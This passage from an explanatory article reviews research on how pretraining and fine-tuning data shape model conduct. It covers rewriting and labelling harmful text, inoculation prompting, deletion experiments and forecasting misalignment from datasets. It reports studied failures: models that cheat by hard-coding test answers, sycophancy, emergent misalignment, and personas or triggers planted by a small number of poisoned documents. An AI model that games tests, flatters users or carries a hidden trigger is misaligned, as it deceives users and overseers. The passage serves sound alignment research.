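This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few documents can outweigh a great many. The other 98 percent of the fine-tuning examples were neutral between charter and price, so all of the fine-tuning data that distinguished them favored price. A few contemptuous replies among thousands of patient ones would have much more contrary data to outweigh. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, in a deliberately simple setting.

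### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used a language model to change the harmful documents. The model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as educational text that explained the sensitive material. It turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into articles that teach the moral lesson.

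The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on progressively more of this material, then gave them all the same instruction and safety training. That training made all the models they compared refuse nearly every harmful request, so they tested the models again after a little fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
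|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8 percent |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6 percent |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 percent |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 percent |

Training only on the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This resembles the finding that training on some 4chan posts made later training more effective. But the safest-text model was only 5 points worse, and the experiment had no control that removed an equal amount of text at random.

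Rewriting the mildly harmful documents improved the result most, by 10.2 points over deleting them. Refusals added another 8.5 points and moral education 5.1, although the paper describes moral education as the largest gain. The steps always came in the same order, and these figures, like sequential attributable fractions, can depend on that order. Moral education might have achieved more if it had come first. Each step also added more artificial text, and no version contained a similar amount of artificial text on a harmless topic.

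### Labeling bad text instead of deleting it

An older method leaves bad documents unchanged but labels them as bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate the training text and trained models to predict text given its rating. Users can then ask for text with a good rating. The method reduced undesirable output up to tenfold and preserved the model's performance on other tasks.

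In principle, labeling documents as good or bad has the same effect on a model's output as deleting the bad ones with the same classifier. Suppose that 10 percent of documents are contemptuous, and the classifier catches four fifths of them and flags nothing else. Deletion leaves 2 contemptuous documents for every 90 others, or 2.2 percent. Labeling leaves the same 2.2 percent among the documents marked good, so a model asked for good text should be contemptuous equally often. But the model trained with labels also learns from the 8 percent that deletion would remove, including whatever useful knowledge those documents contain and what contempt looks like.

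*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares five ways of using such ratings in pretraining and finds that labeling works best overall for both conduct and ability, though filtering did better on a programming test.

Maini and colleagues combined labels with their other methods by inserting a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. The success rate of harmful requests fell to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning. The tags also let them steer the model as it wrote, by discarding the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag.

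### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, which kept training on insecure code from causing broad misalignment, also leaves the bad responses in the data but adds an instruction to the training prompts requesting them. The test prompts omit this instruction, in the hope that the model will then not behave badly.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on data that taught both a useful skill and a fault. In one dataset, every solution to a programming problem cheated by hard-coding the answer to the test shown in the prompt. The researchers added to the training prompts an instruction to write code that passed only that test. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. Models trained with two of the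 four instructions they tried also solved more problems than before training.

The method also reduced flattery, hostility in online arguments, and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Instructions that more strongly produced the fault before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions, so their strength could not be compared. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

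In a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can target one part of a mixture. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French. In another test, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code.

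Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising, which leaves training less to change. A simple model illustrates this. Let a single number θ determine the probability p of a contemptuous reply:

**p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))**

Training on a contemptuous reply increases θ in proportion to the slope of ln p, which is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model replies contemptuously. If p is 0.05, the slope is 0.95. If an instruction to be contemptuous has already raised p to 0.95, the slope is 0.05, so the same document increases θ only one nineteenth as much.

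However, the fault can remain and appear when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of 90 personal answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, all in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, GPT-4.1 trained on this data claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in nine of ten models when no instruction was added. With the inoculation prompt present, those models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

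### Whether these methods shift the distribution

Adding good documents changes the average without changing any existing document, unlike Rose's population strategy. In the earlier chatbot example, the 5,100 bad documents supply a total dose of 7,000. A developer could halve the dose by making every bad document half as bad, or by adding 350 very patient replies with a weight of −10 each. If the response is linear, either method lowers contempt from 40 to 20 percent. But the second method leaves all 5,100 bad documents unchanged, so the improvement depends entirely on the 350 new ones.

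*Alignment Pretraining* reduced a model's bad choices from 45 to 9 percent by adding good documents that made up about 1 percent of the text, so deleting them would restore most of the misbehavior. These documents sit at the extreme good end of the mixture, and their effect is evidence that a small share of extreme documents can largely determine a model's behavior, at least when they improve it. That small share still amounted to roughly 7.5 million documents.

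Good documents may also protect a model only in the situations they cover, as the results from mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations suggested. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Similarly, adding patient replies about programming might not stop a chatbot from being contemptuous toward beginners at chess.

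Rewriting the documents with scores of 1 to 3 is closer to Rose's strategy, because it improves the mildly bad documents. Inoculation prompting also resembles that strategy, in that it can make the same small change to every document. But like a vaccine, it weakens the effect of exposure without reducing the exposure itself.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) changed a larger share of their training documents than most studies do. They inserted a short comment into every document that a classifier rated as harmful and into an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. About 10 percent of the documents received a comment, but the comments added only 0.55 percent to the total text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and gave them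 all the same later training.

Models that read the comments throughout pretraining followed the written values better and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than either an ordinary model or one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. Adding the same comments only at the end of pretraining made the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, but didn't improve its choices in the dilemmas. The benefits shrank when later training didn't use the same assistant character. Even in this experiment, 90 percent of the documents had no comment, and the original harmful text remained.

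None of these studies compares adding with removing on equal terms.

| Comparison | Amount of data changed | Equal amounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or adding good documents (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 9.3 percent of pretraining data replaced; about 1 percent added | No |
| Adding good or bad documents (*Alignment Pretraining*) | About 1 percent each | Yes |
| Adding good or bad documents (OpenAI) | About 340 million tokens each | Yes |
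| Deleting, rewriting, then adding refusals (Maini and colleagues) | More artificial text at each step | No |
| Ignoring harmful documents or adding comments (Minder and colleagues) | 5.5 percent of tokens ignored; 0.55 percent added | No |
| Comments throughout or only at the end (Minder and colleagues) | The same comments | Yes |
| Ordinary or inoculated prompts (Wichers and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) | The same responses | Yes |

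In two of the three unequal comparisons, the addition was much smaller than the removal but had a larger effect, so the advantage of adding can't come from changing more text. It could come from better targeting, since researchers wrote the additions to teach particular behavior, while the filters deleted whatever matched a list or a score. A fairer test would delete the most influential 1 percent of documents from one model's training data and add 1 percent of good documents to another's, with random deletion and neutral additions as controls.

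### What new text brings with it

Rose's demand for proof of safety before adding anything new also applies to artificial documents, because they can contain their own errors. Maini and colleagues print an example in which the model rewrote a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and child. The printed part omits the place and date, and describes people hanging from trees, which the caption never mentions. An error like that would hardly affect a benchmark score, but the rewritten collection contains about 100 billion tokens, far more than anyone could check. Minder and colleagues had people review sample comments before choosing a model to write the rest.

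Rewriting may also make the text less varied. Maini and colleagues used 12 kinds of instruction, asking for formats from podcasts to classroom lectures, and *Alignment Pretraining* used six models as writers. Even so, a few models following a few instructions probably produce a narrower range of text than the millions of people who wrote the web pages.

The rewriting model may also pass on its own traits, and this drawback is the hardest to see. One of the models that wrote Olmo 3's preference data passed on its habit of abandoning correct answers. If one model rewrote every mildly dismissive page on the web, each new page might carry a trace of that model's faults. The developer would then have replaced one mass of mildly bad documents with another whose faults were more uniform. Using several models would help only if their faults differed. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation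 can block traits that pass through seemingly unrelated data, but the developer has to know which trait to name in the prompt.

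## How can a developer find out which explanation holds for a given behavior?

Deleting the top-ranked documents reduced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests but didn't fix most of Olmo 3's habits. A developer whose chatbot is contemptuous therefore can't assume that deletion will work or that it will fail, and has to run retraining tests on the chatbot's own data.

A developer first needs to train several models on the unchanged data to measure how much the rate of contempt varies by chance, and to test copies saved after each training stage to find where the contempt first appears. It also helps to measure different kinds of bad behavior separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change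 in one behavior. A deletion that reduced contempt might therefore increase deception without changing the total.

### Deleting the top-ranked documents, then training on them alone

A developer can first delete the top-ranked 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent of documents, retrain each time, and compare the results with random deletions of the same sizes. If a few documents are responsible, the rate of the behavior should fall steeply at the smallest deletion and then level off. Rosser and Lee used a language model's ratings to plot how Olmo 3's habit of presenting both sides changed as they deleted more documents. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they deleted documents at random.

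That result could mean that the documents contribute about equally or that the ranking is bad. Training on the top-ranked documents alone helps distinguish these possibilities. In the earlier chatbot example, 100 abusive documents supply a dose of 2,000, and 5,000 dismissive ones supply a dose of 5,000. The table adds a case in which the ranking mistakenly selects 100 harmless documents instead.

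| Case | Contempt after deleting the top 100 | Contempt after training on the top 100 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear response | 28.6 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Saturates at 1,500 | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Needs more than 6,000 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Failed ranking | 40 percent | 0 percent |

Deleting the top-ranked documents can leave a model's contempt unchanged, either because other documents have the same effect or because the ranking missed the documents responsible. Only if the deleted documents were redundant can they produce contempt when a model is trained on them alone.

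A test that trains on a small subset of the data needs a random subset of the same size for comparison, and enough repetition to match the original number of training steps. How to interpret the result also depends on the rest of the data. When every example was bad advice, training on even the least influential ones made a model misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues used an even mix of good and bad advice, a random fifth still caused misalignment, but the least influential fifth, almost entirely good advice, caused none.

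Neither test shows how documents in the middle of the ranking affect the model. A dataset might contain a few documents that strongly promote the behavior, a few that counteract it, and many in between that all have about the same influence. The developer can check this by dividing the ranking into ten equal parts and training a separate model on each. If only the model trained on the top-ranked part showed contempt, that would suggest that the extreme documents drive the behavior. A steady decline in contempt from the first part to the last would mean that influence is unequal but widely spread, and equal rates in all ten models would mean that almost any part of the data is enough. However, if it takes more than a tenth of the data to produce contempt, all ten models may look fine.

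### Replacing documents, restoring them and removing sources

A developer can replace the responses in documents instead of deleting the documents. Google DeepMind prefers replacement because it keeps the prompts the same, changes the model more than deletion does, and avoids training on a set so small that the model overfits.

The method requires a second training dataset that has produced a model without the fault. The developer first trains the original pretrained model on this second dataset. If the fault persists, it probably comes from pretraining, or neither dataset settles how the model should behave. If the fault disappears, the developer keeps the second dataset's prompts but has a model from the original family answer them. If the fault then returns, it must come from the responses. The developer can then take one group of prompts at a time and compare the effect of swapping its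 responses with the effect of dropping the group, as in the experiment on Gemini's confusion about dates. Google DeepMind chose most of its groups by guessing which might matter, so the method can miss a group that nobody thinks of.

Restoring deleted documents tests whether they are enough to cause the behavior when combined with other data. The developer adds them to a dataset that doesn't produce the behavior and compares the result with that of adding random documents. In a version of this test, Rosser and Lee added the documents ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, and those documents were enough to cause refusal.

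Removing whole sources from the training data can reveal a fault too slight to detect in any single document, such as a habit of the language model that wrote the responses. As a control, the developer can remove other sources that supply about as many documents.

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on one behavior. The following table combines findings from separate experiments, and its recommendations are untested as a set.

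| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | First action |
|---|---|---|
| A small targeted deletion works far better than random deletion | A few documents are responsible | Delete them and check what the model loses |
| Targeted deletion works somewhat better at every size, and the ten parts show a slope | Influence is unequal but widely spread | Look for a shared source or grading rule |
| Deleting the top documents does nothing, but they cause the behavior alone, more than random documents do | Redundancy | Find the other sufficient groups and treat them all together |
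| Random parts of the data work as well as top-ranked ones | A mild mass, or a persona | Change who writes the responses, or add counterexamples |
| Dropping a group does nothing, but replacing its responses works | The rest of the data also produces the behavior, and the replacements counteract it | Keep the replacements |
| The behavior appears before this stage, or after training on unrelated data | An earlier stage taught it | Repeat the tests on that stage's data |

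If a developer can be sure that some documents contain none of the trait, training on them can help distinguish the effect of a persona from that of many mildly bad documents.

### How many training runs a test needs

Suppose the rate of contempt has a standard deviation of σ between training runs on the same data, and the developer wants to detect a difference of δ between targeted and random deletion. By the usual formula, the number of runs needed for each is about

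**n = 16σ²/δ²**

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If σ and δ are both 3 percentage points, each condition needs 16 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With the 12 runs that Paulo and colleagues used, the smallest difference a developer can reliably detect is slightly larger than σ.

Data changes often have smaller effects than that. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied more between runs than it did with any change to the data or training method. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 runs per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. But the model's written reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs, so a developer who cared only about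 the language would have needed far fewer runs.

Fixing the data order does little to reduce the noise between training runs. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order vary, 0.0076 when only the weights vary, and 0.0072 when only the order varies.

Testing four deletion sizes, each with a random control and 12 runs per condition, takes 96 training runs. That is affordable for a small add-on trained on 6,000 examples. At the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimated for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 96 runs would cost $264 million. Developers can save some money by reusing the random-deletion models as controls for every ranking method and every behavior.

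### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Developers can save money by testing on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The 57-million-parameter models generally ranked the datasets much as the largest models did, with 175 times less compute. This held even on tests where the small models answered no better than chance. The smallest models, with 370 times less compute, predicted the largest models' results poorly on two of the six tests, both question-answering tests.

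Small models were less reliable for choosing individual documents. Small models of every size selected documents that were better for the 760-million-parameter model than random ones, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the larger model's compute.

Comparisons between similar datasets are harder. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 datasets and used the 150-million-parameter versions to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. The predictions were right about 80 percent of the time. Predictions for several benchmarks improved when the researchers measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A developer could measure the probability of a contemptuous reply in the same way, since it can change in a small model long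 before the model starts writing such replies.

The training settings matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a dataset with a more thoroughly deduplicated version of it and found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed which one was better. They explain this with an approximation for how one step changes the loss on a test:

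**change in loss ≈ −η(g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg**

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training data, g_test is the gradient on the test, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures how well the training data match the test. The second term grows faster with η and can outweigh the first. Suppose g_test · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 60 for A and 20 for B. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss more (0.00097 compared with 0.00089). At 0.01, B lowers it more (0.008 compared with 0.007). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend very low learning rates for small test models. At these rates, a 125-million-parameter model's ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

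These three studies measured loss or accuracy rather than behavior, and there are reasons to expect behavior to transfer less well between model sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to emergent misalignment, although it used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset. The most influential examples also differ between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using scores from the 14-billion-parameter version, the filtering had only half the effect of filtering with the smaller model's own scores. Small models therefore seem better suited to comparing whole datasets than to deciding which documents to delete for a larger model.

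### Predicting misalignment before training

A developer might avoid some of these training runs by having a language model read the data and predict the result. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of this with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will make a failure such as deception or sycophancy more common. The researchers trained the models and measured the failures with multiple-choice questions. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training data caused in the same model.

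The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared as riskier than one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a prediction. Showing three of them how weaker models had behaved after the same training raised their scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, so results from weaker models help somewhat in predicting how stronger ones will behave.

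The best method, which scored 0.80, uses one language model to sample the dataset and report any corrupting patterns, and another to rate how strongly the data push toward each of the 16 failures. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each failure appeared in other training runs and how common it was in the target model beforehand. The test used stronger models and different datasets than those used to fit the statistical model.

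The highest of a dataset's 16 ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures the dataset caused. So datasets that strongly encourage one failure tend to cause several, which fits the persona account. But the method mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is. It barely distinguishes between models trained on the same dataset, and it doesn't show which documents are responsible.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the forecasts could guide a filter. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset, and deleted the 244 that a classifier flagged with the forecasts' help. All four models in the main comparison showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than they did without filtering, though for one model a classifier without forecasts did equally well. For three models, they also ran a control that removed conversations at random.

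| Model | Increase in misaligned answers, no filtering | After deleting the 244 flagged conversations | After deleting 244 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the filter. Only Qwen's improvement is clearly larger than the half-point change that the researchers consider too small to affect behavior. They also had another AI system hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning its behavior was from 1 to 10. Training raised the score by 0.13 without filtering and 0.09 with filtering, a difference that could easily be chance.

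UltraChat may contain too little bad data for a filter to help much. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, the filter reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26 percent in one model and 59 percent in another.

### Searching a billion documents

Bad documents are much rarer in pretraining text, and this makes even a good classifier wasteful. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a billion documents are bad. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity catches 900,000 of the million bad documents. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 10 million of the 999 million good ones. Only 8 percent of the documents it flags are bad:

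**900,000 / (900,000 + 9,990,000) = 8.3 percent**

In a fine-tuning dataset where a tenth of the examples are bad, 91 percent of the flagged examples would be bad. Success on a small mixture can be misleading, though. The language model's ratings worked perfectly in Rosser and Lee's mixture, where half the examples were bad, even though they wrongly selected 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, only about 3.5 percent of the documents they flagged in the pretraining text would be bad, because bad documents are much rarer there.

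Discarding 10 million good documents may be acceptable, since they are only 1 percent of the collection, but the 100,000 bad documents the classifier misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford warn that models which learn efficiently may pick up a behavior from a few mislabeled examples. 250 documents were enough to teach a model a rare trigger.

Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch the mildly bad documents also removes far more harmless ones. Suppose that the billion documents include 1 million abusive ones, 50 million slightly dismissive ones and 949 million harmless ones. Suppose also that the classifier's scores follow a normal curve within each group. The dismissive documents score one standard deviation higher on average than the harmless ones, and the abusive documents score high enough on average that the original threshold still catches 90 percent of them.

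| Share of dismissive documents caught | Share of harmless documents discarded | Share of the whole collection discarded | Dismissive share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent (original threshold) | 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 16 percent | 18 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent | 63 percent | 1.3 percent |

Removing 90 percent of the dismissive documents means discarding nearly two thirds of the collection, and it lowers the dismissive share only from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. If the model's contempt levels off before the dismissive share reaches 1.3 percent, this filtering won't reduce it.

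A second, more careful classifier could recheck the flagged documents and keep many of the harmless ones, but it would have to read 626 million documents at the lowest threshold, compared with 15 million at the original one. Mistakes do less damage if developers label or rewrite flagged documents instead of removing them, because wrongly flagged pages then stay in the training data in some form.
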